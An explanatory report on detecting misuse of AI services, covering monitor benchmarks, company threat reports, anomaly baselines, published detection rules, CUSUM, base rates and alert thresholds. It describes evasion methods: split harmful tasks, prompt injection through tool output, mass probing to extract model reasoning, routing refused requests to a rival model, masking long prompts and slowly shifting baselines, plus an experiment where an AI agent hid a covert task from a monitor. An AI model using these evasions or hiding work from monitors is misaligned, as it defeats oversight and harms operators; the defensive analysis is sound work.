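An attacker's preparations are sometimes visible before the main campaign. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. An operator who noticed thousands of different failed attempts at the same goal would have had an early warning.

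Anthropic doesn't say how many legitimate accounts it has mistaken for part of a campaign. That number matters because a small company that sends its staff's requests through one gateway can look much like a reseller.

### A benchmark for monitors that read whole conversations

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether a monitor can recognise a harmful task that a user has split into parts. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. In some, the user makes three to thirteen innocent-looking requests that together serve a harmful goal. In others, a tool returns text containing a prompt injection. Others are harmless and included for comparison. The scenarios came from earlier test collections, and Google's Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's messages and the tools' output.

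The monitor is a second model that reads the conversation as it grows and rates how suspicious it is, usually from 1 to 10. The researchers compared 17 set-ups and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. They measured how many harmful conversations each set-up flagged, and how many it flagged at the right time.

The right time to raise an alarm begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the user's or attacker's goal. In one example, the agent agrees to send a deceptive email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, while one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

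With Gemma 4 also serving as the monitor, four of the set-ups gave these results:

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks flagged | At the right time | Injections flagged | At the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without context | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The combined purpose of the tasks, from the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | exceeded the false-alarm limit | – |
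| The agent's latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Relevant quotations that a separate step extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Monitors that could use the whole conversation flagged about 95% of the split tasks, compared with 78% for the monitor that was given only the latest message. The 78% is surprisingly high, perhaps partly because the agent's messages usually contained some of its reasoning about the task, so a single message could reveal more than a single user request would.

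The monitor that judged the tasks' combined purpose did best on split tasks but failed on injections, where its false-alarm rate never fell below 63%. In the harmless half of the injection test, the agent receives the same kind of malicious instruction but ignores it, so a monitor has to judge what the agent does, not just react to alarming text, to tell the two halves apart. An operator who tested monitors only on split tasks could easily choose one that fails on injections.

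On split tasks, most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Early alarms are a serious fault in a program that automatically stops the agent, but less of a problem in one that alerts a human reviewer, who may welcome the extra time.

When the agent refused the first harmful step, the action-based monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. But an operator looking for customers with bad intentions might want those alerts, since the user did try to get the agent to do something harmful.

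On the hypothetical day with a million sessions, a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean almost 100,000 false alarms for about 95 hits. The benchmark is more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting how they would perform on real traffic. One model wrote all the agents' messages, and a language model decided where the harm began in the split tasks. In a check on 40 conversations, two models chose exactly the same message as the starting point only 67.5% of the time. The main results also don't measure how well the monitors would perform against an attacker trying to fool them.

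Each transcript is a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test detection across sessions or accounts. Giving a monitor more history may not be enough to detect attacks spread across them. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. The monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs, much like the running total in the odds calculation, while monitors that were only shown more of the history missed it.

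### From one lead to a picture of the threat

Most of the public evidence on campaigns that involve many accounts comes from companies' reports on what they have caught. The most useful cases describe how someone first noticed the activity.

On 11 September 2025, a group of websites that looked like independent local newspapers published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's investigators found that about 70 of the sites used the same hosting, connected them to one Claude account, and traced the operation to a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Asking a model to rewrite a news story is a normal request, and the sign of coordination was on the public web rather than in the AI service's logs.

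Another investigation began with a tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to its platform after earlier violations. Anthropic then found an account producing political tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. The same person used the same template to advertise shops, so the form of the requests alone would not have distinguished propaganda from marketing.

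In May 2026, a blocked request led Anthropic to discover a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The request was for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. A classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, but the subject and a connection to a military institute worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate. The platform's developers hid its content by using a zero data retention service, which doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them. They also set up the software to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developers regained access within days. The company does not claim that the researchers meant any harm.

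After an investigation, Anthropic typically bans the accounts, builds detectors for the behaviour it observed, and shares web addresses and other identifying details with other companies, so one case can provide leads for the next. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the report through tips from other organisations. It credits its own detection or investigations for the other seven, in most cases without explaining what first raised suspicion.

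In most of these hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work as well as giving advice, and individuals ran campaigns that would previously have required a team. In influence operations, people increasingly seem to put their instructions into files that an agent reuses over many sessions, so a single prompt reveals less of the plan.

Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse. The report is therefore strong evidence that such campaigns exist, but weak evidence of how common they are. It also gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The closest figure comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had reason to suspect the group.

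*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by the Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

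They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They added the three parts because multiplying them could give a score of zero to a user who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score shows how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk (0.27). The median account used 16 techniques. An espionage group that received the maximum score of 100 used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues say the group differed in how it linked the techniques together, with an AI agent carrying out one stage after another. A monitor that only counts suspicious actions would have missed this difference.

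The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers really did shift towards work inside networks they had already broken into, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at finding the riskier accounts, and no better at finding the others, the share would have risen by the same amount without any change in what attackers did. The sample is also selective because it includes only accounts whose activity the researchers knew in enough detail to classify.

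Google reports a similar trend. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI in late 2025 to speed up target research, deception and malware development. By May, the group was reporting a move from early experiments to use on an "industrial scale". The group's September edition, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", covers misuse of Google's Gemini and other companies' tools.

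Google's agreement with Anthropic is only partly independent confirmation, because both companies choose what to publish and learn from misuse of their own models. But Google Threat Intelligence Group also draws on investigations of break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, carries out for the organisations affected. These investigations start with a victim, so they can uncover uses of AI that the model's operator never noticed.

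## What counts as unusual use

Many of the warning signs in these cases, such as a burst of requests or a cluster that suddenly grows, are meaningful only when compared with normal use. The record of normal use is the baseline, and any use that departs from it is an anomaly, whether or not it is harmful.

Analysts often measure the departure in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely values usually spread around their average. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's assistant handles an average of 2,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 200, and one day it handles 2,900. That count is

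(2,900 − 2,000) / 200 = 4.5

standard deviations above the average, which is clearly an anomaly. Somebody may have stolen the firm's access key, or it may be the last day of the tax year.

### Anomalies, known attacks and harm

A detector for known attacks compares new use with a record of past abuse, rather than with normal use, and raises an alert if the two are similar. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, a list of warnings that customers can receive about AI applications they run on Azure, includes alerts from both kinds of detector. For "Access from suspicious IP", the software checks whether a request came from a network address that Microsoft's researchers have connected with attacks elsewhere. This works on an application's first day because it requires no knowledge of normal use.

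The "volume anomaly" alert goes off when the number of requests and answers doesn't fit the application's past use. It is meant to catch "wallet attacks", which are attempts to run up the customer's bill. An "access anomaly" is a change in how requests arrive, such as a new range of addresses, a different program or another login method. A thief with a stolen key would probably cause at least one of these changes, but so would a firm that moved offices, and Microsoft acknowledges that valid requests can set off the alert. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, a post on a Microsoft blog (anas_hadidi, 2025), advises customers to replace their keys if they suspect that somebody has obtained them.

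Two more alerts concern what the application does. One reports an unexpected tool call, and the other reports a type of sensitive information, such as bank details, that the model's answers have not contained before. The sensitive-data alert stays off for a while on a new application because there is no past use to compare with. Microsoft rates all these anomaly alerts as medium or low severity, and rates suspicious addresses and known phishing links as high. This seems reasonable, since an anomaly shows only that something differs from the usual pattern, which is a weaker reason for suspicion than a match with a known attack.

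Harmful use can also look normal. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers, which posed as an AI server left open to the internet. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use it, yet the largest category of prompts was arithmetic, such as a request to multiply 7 by 8, with 31,639 prompts through one interface alone. The senders were probably checking whether a working model would answer, but the same questions would look ordinary on a homework service.

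Finally, normal use changes over time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.1 billion requests that 314,970 users sent to one AI platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, newer users tended to send longer prompts, and the most popular models changed. An operator still using the first month's baseline at the end of the year would have flagged much ordinary use as unusual. Ordinary change usually spreads across many unrelated customers, while an attack often involves a few accounts or a shared method, but neither pattern is reliable.

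### Which baseline to use

An operator can compare an account with its own history, with similar accounts, or with the whole service. Microsoft's Sentinel, a product for monitoring company networks, makes all three comparisons, according to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics*.

An account's own history is best for noticing that somebody else has taken it over. The history can include the owner's writing style as well as addresses and hours of use. *PromptPrint* (2026) explores whether prompting style can help identify a person, using 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users. But a new account has no history, and many attackers change accounts before they build one. Microsoft says some of Sentinel's anomaly rules typically learn from 7 to 21 days of history. A baseline that short can easily leave out the end of a month, when a bookkeeping firm may be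 busiest.

Comparing an account with its own history also fails when the account has been abusive from the start. SRI, a research institute that built an early intrusion detector called NIDES, notes in its slides that abuse is "normal" for insiders who misuse their access. Similarly, if a customer has generated scam letters every day since signing up, today's scam letters won't differ from their past use.

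An operator can catch this customer by comparing the account with similar ones, if the comparison group is well chosen. Soto's *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security* recommends separating people from automated accounts. Automated accounts run at all hours and call tools repeatedly, so activity at 3 a.m. is unremarkable for them. A person who normally asks questions in office hours and suddenly runs commands through the model deserves more attention. But if software groups accounts by behaviour, a large campaign can become its own group, in which case Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would have looked average beside one another.

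A baseline for the whole service covers new accounts and can show a surge involving thousands of them. It misses small changes, because 300 extra requests are invisible among a million. It may also match few customers' usage. Nixon and colleagues found that most models on the platform, including many popular ones, received the majority of their requests from relatively few users. An average over all requests therefore mainly reflects the heaviest users, and a small customer can look unusual just because it is small.

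### Four hard cases

Suppose the bookkeeping firm hires a security researcher to test its assistant. The researcher sends hundreds of jailbreak attempts in a day. They are unusual by any sensible baseline and match known attacks, but the firm has asked for them. The prompts don't prove this, so the operator needs outside information, such as a contract or a list of approved testers. If the tests continue for months, jailbreaking becomes normal for the researcher's account. A baseline drawn from the account's own history would give little warning if a criminal stole the key and used it for jailbreaking.

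A new use that goes viral can look like coordinated activity. In one month of their data, Nixon and colleagues saw little use of a popular model until about the middle of the month, when many users became active at similar times. They suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications could explain the surge, perhaps because somebody was spreading traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits. A popular post recommending the model could produce a similar pattern. Identical wording wouldn't show which explanation was right, because people copy prompts from social media. The operator would have to look at what the accounts were doing and whether anything else connected them.

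A patient attacker avoids anomalies by keeping every measurement near the average, so lowering the alert threshold a little will not help. The operator has to measure something else. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) does this for model copying by comparing whole batches of queries with trusted normal traffic. A copier's questions may each be ordinary but cover subjects in unusual proportions. The paper's best method, maximum mean discrepancy, checks whether queries within each set resemble one another more than they resemble queries in the other set. The researchers tested 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones and report high detection rates with almost no false alarms. The method would probably do much worse against a company that forwards its own customers' questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot did.

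The method also depends on having normal traffic that the operator can trust, and past traffic often contains abuse. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts among about 2.6 million exchanges in *WildChat*, a public set of chats. Software that learned normal use from this collection could treat these jailbreaks as normal. A later, larger version has huge spikes in conversations and network addresses. This activity did not look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, discarded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of it. The study also removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or had sent too many conversations, which together accounted for 677,000 conversations.

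If an operator keeps updating its baseline of normal use, an attacker can increase the abuse slowly enough for each new level to become normal. SRI lists this gradual increase as a way to defeat NIDES, which updated its profiles daily. If the operator freezes the baseline instead, ordinary changes in use cause more and more false alarms. SRI suggests group profiles, tests for trends and fixed prohibitions. A prohibition doesn't depend on what is normal, so a ban on scam letters still applies if half the customers write them.

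### A published rule for long prompts

Splunk, a company whose software searches logs, publishes detection rules for Claude models that customers rent through Amazon's Bedrock service. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts* is meant to catch prompt injection, data theft and abuse. By default, the search runs once an hour on an hour of logs. It calculates the average number of input tokens and the standard deviation, and flags each prompt that is both

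- more than one standard deviation above the average, and
- longer than 1,000 tokens.

In a bell curve, about 68% of values are within one standard deviation of the average and about 16% are above that range. If prompt lengths followed a bell curve and the 1,000-token minimum did not exclude any of the prompts above that range, the rule would flag about 160,000 of every million requests.

Prompt lengths do not follow a bell curve, however, because real collections contain many short prompts and a few enormous ones, which raise the average well above the typical length. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found an average of 296 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,609. A bell curve with those values would give 43% of prompts a length below zero. *FineServe* (2026) models the lengths with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lengths form a bell curve. *ServeGen* (2025) combines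 a log-normal with a Pareto distribution, which falls off slowly, to account for the longest prompts.

On a log-normal curve with WildChat's average and standard deviation, the cut would be about 1,900 tokens and would flag 2.7% of prompts, or 27,000 in a million. This is much less than 16%, but still 270 alerts for every harmful session on the hypothetical day with 100 of them. RuleHound's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts* (2026), a catalogue entry for the rule, mentions a description that sets the cut at 15 standard deviations instead of one. That cut would flag about 500 prompts in a million on the same curve.

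The 1,000-token minimum may not reduce the number much. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median input was thousands of tokens in every month, and the average over the year was about 5,850. These inputs include earlier turns and standing instructions, while WildChat's figure counts only what users wrote. Splunk's rule also uses the full input, so an innocent conversation can cross the threshold just by getting longer. Splunk lists long conversations and complex questions as likely causes of false alarms.

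The rule calculates its baseline from the same prompts it tests. For example, if an hour contains 98 prompts of 500 tokens, one of 10,000 and one of 100,000, the largest prompt raises the average and standard deviation so much that the cutoff becomes about 11,600 tokens. The rule flags the largest prompt but misses the 10,000-token prompt, although it is 20 times the usual length. An attacker could hide a long prompt by sending an even longer one from another account.

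Splunk's companion rule, *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens*, flags a user whose longest answer is more than two standard deviations above that user's own average. By default, each user's "historical" baseline also covers only an hour. With five answers or fewer, the rule can never flag anyone, because the longest answer raises the standard deviation too much. With 100 answers whose lengths follow a bell curve, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will exceed the threshold, so the rule tends to flag busy users.

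Both rules are off by default. When a customer turns one on, it adds a small amount to a risk score instead of creating a full alert. This suits such weak evidence better, since a long prompt may matter when it comes with other signs.

### A topic that grows slowly

Alarms on single readings also miss gradual changes. Microsoft's *Configure AI threat detection workbooks* gives the example of a gradual rise in low-severity prompt injection attempts, which together may indicate that someone is probing the service. Factories have long had the same problem with machines that drift slightly out of adjustment, and one method they use to detect this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

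Suppose a topic normally receives 100 prompts a day, with a standard deviation of 10. Over four days it receives 115, 118, 112 and 120. An alarm at 130, three standard deviations above average, never sounds. CUSUM instead adds up each day's excess over 105:

new total = max(0, old total + today's count − 105).

The total cannot fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't offset a later attack.

| Day | Prompts | Excess over 105 | Running total |
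|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 118 | 13 | 23 |
| 3 | 112 | 7 | 30 |
| 4 | 120 | 15 | 45 |

With a limit of 40, the alert comes on day 4. With a limit of 20, it comes on day 2.

The extra 5 above the average is an allowance for ordinary variation. Without it, small random excesses would build up quickly. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the rise the analyst wants to detect. An allowance of 5 is therefore best for a rise of 10 prompts a day. For that rise, it gives the shortest average detection delay of any method with the same average time between false alarms.

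In this example, the lower limit raises the alarm two days sooner but causes many more false alarms. According to a table from SAS, a statistical software company, the average time between false alarms is about 335 days with a limit of 40 and 39 days with a limit of 20. The table below also includes alarms on single days, with figures calculated from a bell curve.

| Alarm | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a steady rise of 15 prompts a day |
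|---|---|---|
| One day above 130 | 741 | 15 |
| One day above 127.5 | 336 | 9.5 |
| Running total above 40 | 335 | 4.8 |
| One day above 119.5 | 39 | 3.1 |
| Running total above 20 | 39 | 2.7 |

At one false alarm in about 335 days, CUSUM halves the delay. At one in 39 days, it is only slightly faster than a simple daily alarm, so most of the gain there comes from accepting more false alarms. CUSUM can also be slower than a single-day alarm, though an operator can run both. With the standard settings in JMP, a statistics program, CUSUM takes an average of 2.6 days to detect a jump of three standard deviations, compared with two days for a single-day alarm.

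An operator may watch thousands of topics. At the higher limit, each topic produces one false alarm in 335 days, so 1,000 topics would produce about three a day. At the lower limit, they would produce about 26 a day.

Real traffic would probably produce more false alerts. The figures assume that each day's count is independent of the last, but Nixon and colleagues found that busy periods tend to follow busy periods. They also found more traffic on weekdays than at weekends, so an operator should at least compare each day with the same day in other weeks. Even a correct CUSUM alert shows only that a topic has grown. For example, if the topic is search keywords for mattress shops, someone still has to find out whether the growth came from a spam network or a sale.

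### Why anomaly detection disappointed in network security

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a well-known explanation of these difficulties in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why companies, despite years of research, rarely used machine learning to find anomalies on their networks and relied mostly on descriptions of known attacks. They argued that machine learning is poorly suited to the task. Learning programs are good at recognising things similar to examples they have seen, but an anomaly detector learns from examples of normal use and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the examples cover all normal use.

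Sommer and Paxson added several more specific problems. Errors have unusually serious consequences, because reviewers have to investigate false alarms and a missed attack can do serious damage. Good training data is scarce, and traffic varies enormously even without attacks. A "semantic gap" separates a statistical anomaly from an explanation staff can act on. Detectors are also very hard to test properly, and attackers adapt to them.

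The problem of variety applies fully to language models. On the platform Nixon and colleagues studied, inputs ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, and requests to most models came in bursts. People can also ask about anything, so no baseline will cover all harmless subjects. Sommer and Paxson recommended adding up traffic over longer periods to reduce the variation, which is partly why CUSUM works on daily counts. Clustering avoids some of the difficulty because it can reveal a spam network by the similarity of its requests to one another, without a complete picture of normal use.

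The semantic gap is narrower than it was in 2010. A network monitor might report only an unusual number of bytes, but an AI service's operator can have a model read the prompts and explain what seems wrong. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models did this for login records. Each model graded an anomaly from 0 to 5 and gave a confidence level, a list of suspicious signs and a short reason. Such an explanation saves the reviewer time, but it can be wrong, and it cannot supply facts missing from the text, such as whether the customer owes the amount on an invoice.

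Training data for ordinary chat is easier to find now that researchers can use WildChat's million conversations, but they still lack reliable labels. Zhao and colleagues ran two programs that detect toxic content on WildChat. At least one program flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the researchers checked messages that only one program had flagged, most were toxic, so neither program alone would have separated normal messages from harmful ones. WildChat is also a poor baseline for a specialized service such as an invoice assistant, because its conversations come from a public chatbot.

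Testing detectors remains as hard as Sommer and Paxson said. Researchers usually mix known attacks into traffic they assume is harmless, as in the 14 pairings for model copying. A detector can do well in such a test partly because the attacks and the other traffic differ in incidental ways, such as their source or writing style.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using anomaly detection to choose a narrow task and to understand the threat before choosing a method. The detector for model copying fits this advice, since it looks for one kind of attack and measures something that the attack is likely to change. Splunk's rule for long prompts uses a single measurement to look for prompt injection, data theft and general abuse, none of which requires a long prompt.

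## How the alert threshold trades missed attacks for false alarms

An operator must choose an alert threshold for every detector, whether it measures prompt length, similarity to known jailbreaks or the growth of a topic. In an invented example, a service handles a million sessions in a day, 100 of them harmful, and its operator can choose between two thresholds for the same detector.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
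|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | about 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Low | 93% | 5% | 93 | about 50,000 | 0.19% |

The low threshold catches 33 more harmful sessions and causes about 49,000 more false alarms, or about 1,485 for each additional harmful session caught. At one minute per alert, the reviewers' work grows from about two eight-hour shifts to 104.

### The threshold curve

Each threshold gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. When the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alert, both rates are zero. Lowering it never reduces either rate, and both reach 100% when everything raises an alert. A detector that raised alerts at random would have equal rates at every threshold, which would put its curve on the diagonal, so a useful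 detector's curve has to lie above that line.

Moving the threshold doesn't make a detector better at distinguishing harmful sessions from harmless ones. To get more hits at the same false-alarm rate, the operator needs a better detector, one with a higher curve. The imaginary system in the first section was better because it got 80 hits with 920 false alarms, while the one above, at its high threshold, gets only 60 hits with about 1,000 false alarms.

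In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind detected requests for help with cyberattacks using probes, small programs that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted total of errors. In an early version, missed attacks had a weight of 1 and false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. This left too many missed attacks, so they raised the weight on missed attacks to 5. The type of probe they eventually selected then missed 8.6% of short attacks instead of 16.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary prompts and from 2.0% to 6.7% on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. The weights also influenced which of 100 trained copies of the probe the researchers used, so the threshold may not account for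 the whole change.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are hits, and the denominator is the share that raise an alert. For the high threshold, b is 0.0001, h is 0.6 and f is 0.001, so the fraction is 5.7%.

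The best-known use of this formula in computer security is in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People usually guess much higher because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

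Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, with two intrusions that affect ten entries each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be correct. If the rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% are correct. The hit rate matters much less. With one false alarm in 100,000, lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of correct alerts only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example required.

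Research on AI misuse often uses much higher base rates. *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors for misbehaving AI agents, reports a hit rate of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6% for a language-model judge. In its test set, 8.1% of cases are harmful, so about 60% of the judge's alerts would be correct. With the same rates, 0.17% of alerts would be correct on the day with a million sessions.

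*StepShield* calls its base rate realistic, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) likewise assumes that about 8% of real queries are malicious. Anthropic found that about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules before the 2026 midterms. The 8% figure covers malicious queries of every kind, while Anthropic's covers a single narrow category, so the two are compatible. But an operator who used the wrong one in the formula would get a very wrong answer.

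The share of alerts that are false also depends on how closely harmless traffic resembles attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that flag AI agents following an attacker's planted instructions. One detector caught 77% of hijacked sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct alert, so only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. The 7.6% figure assumes a mixture of harmless sessions. It would be 11.7% if they were all ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

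### When a lower threshold is worth its false alarms

Precision alone doesn't show which threshold is better, since a correct alert may be worth thousands of false ones. Suppose a session has a probability p of being harmful. A false alarm costs C_f and a miss costs C_m. On average,

- raising an alert costs (1 − p) × C_f, because the alert is wasted if the session is harmless;
- staying silent costs p × C_m.

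An alert is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_f is less than p × C_m. Rearranging gives the rule: raise an alert when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version of the simple rule, which assumes that correct decisions have no costs. In the general version, they can. If reviewers would get to a session too late to prevent all the damage, C_m should include only the damage that an alert would have prevented.

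Suppose a miss costs $50,000, another invented figure. If a false alarm costs $5, the operator should raise an alert whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.01%. If a false alarm costs $50, the cutoff is about 0.1%. Of the roughly 49,000 sessions that raise an alert only at the low threshold, 33 are harmful, or 0.067%. That rate is between the two cutoffs, so lowering the threshold saves money at $5 per false alarm but not at $50.

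The total costs confirm this. The table below adds a middle threshold, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Total cost at $5 per false alarm | Total cost at $50 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | about 1,000 | $2.0 million | $2.05 million |
| Middle | 20 | about 10,000 | $1.05 million | $1.5 million |
| Low | 7 | about 50,000 | $0.6 million | $2.85 million |

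When each false alarm costs $50, the middle threshold is the cheapest of the three. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds about 450 false alarms per extra attack caught, and moving from the middle to the low one adds about 3,100. A missed attack costs as much as 1,000 false alarms at $50 each, so only the first move saves money. At $5 each, it costs as much as 10,000, so both moves save money. An average over the whole range, such as the 1,485 above, can therefore hide a good threshold in between. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, similarly use the costs of mistakes and the likelihood of an attack to choose the best point on a detector's curve.

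*Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when AI systems should pass a decision upwards, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The operator should lower it when the stakes rise, even if the detector hasn't changed. One service may therefore need a much lower threshold for help with biological weapons than for spam. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although it is probably legitimate, which can be rational because the bank would lose the whole amount if the payment were fraudulent.

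Operators make this judgement even if they never express it as a number. Kramár and colleagues treat a rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary prompts as ten times as bad as a one-point rise in missed attacks. On the day with a million sessions, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 sessions, and one point of misses is a single session. Under their weights, a missed attack would then be as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, compared with only 200 under their earlier weights.

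The rule also treats all false alarms as equally harmful. In practice, a false alarm does very little harm if it only triggers a second automatic check, and much more if it interrupts a customer or adds to alert fatigue.

The rule also requires a true probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Elkan notes that some common classifiers rank cases correctly but give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding a suitable threshold for such scores by experiment. Training data can also distort the scores. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions and gives a session a 99% chance of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. In traffic where only one session in 10,000 is harmful, the odds fall to 99 to 9,999, a probability of slightly less than 1%. Elkan proves a formula for this correction, which is valid only if harmful sessions differ in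 frequency but otherwise look the same as in training.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection AI described the Iris Cyber Probe, a new detector for hacking requests. It reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token, so it can raise an alert in the middle of an answer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 traces, which are full records of conversations between users and AI agents (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Some traces came from real use and some from outside suppliers. The researchers generated the rest with an automated attacker that tried to get AI agents to do harmful things.

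A language model divided each trace into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled them harmful or harmless, leaving doubtful ones unlabelled. This produced more than a million labelled chunks for training. Such fine labels train the probe to detect where in a conversation the harm occurs, so that it can flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if a refusal follows.

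The researchers used a separate set of traces to set two thresholds for the probe, one that would flag at most 5% of the harmless traces and one that would flag at most 1%. They then applied both thresholds, unchanged, to 6,282 new traces. For comparison, Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, read the text of each chunk with its context and scored it from 0 to 100.

| Limit when setting the threshold | Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmful traces caught | Harmless traces flagged |
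|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Iris | 65.0% | 80.2% | 0.98% |
| 1% | Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 64.9% | 1.22% |
| 5% | Iris | 93.1% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| 5% | Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 92.6% | 5.85% |

Iris caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at the 5% setting, compared with 72.7% for the text monitor. But its lead nearly disappears for whole traces, because a monitor has to catch only one chunk to flag a trace. Iris is therefore much better at locating harm within a conversation, but at this setting only slightly better at finding harmful conversations. Iris was also trained on the same kind of machine-made labels that the researchers used to grade the test, which may have given it an advantage over a general-purpose model.

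The 93.1% and the 5% cannot go into the precision formula together, even though they resemble the low-threshold rates in the invented example, because one is a share of chunks and the other is a share of traces. The formula needs both rates, and the base rate, for the same unit. The choice of unit can change a rate greatly. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another, a harmless trace of 20 chunks would have an 18% chance of raising an alert. Axelsson raised the same problem in 2000, when he had to decide how many log entries count as one event.

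The trace figures fit the formula. If each of the million sessions is one trace, the 1% setting gives 80 hits and about 9,800 false alarms, and the 5% setting gives 94 hits and about 54,400 false alarms. The lower threshold at the 5% setting adds about 3,200 false alarms per extra hit and reduces precision from 0.8% to 0.17%.

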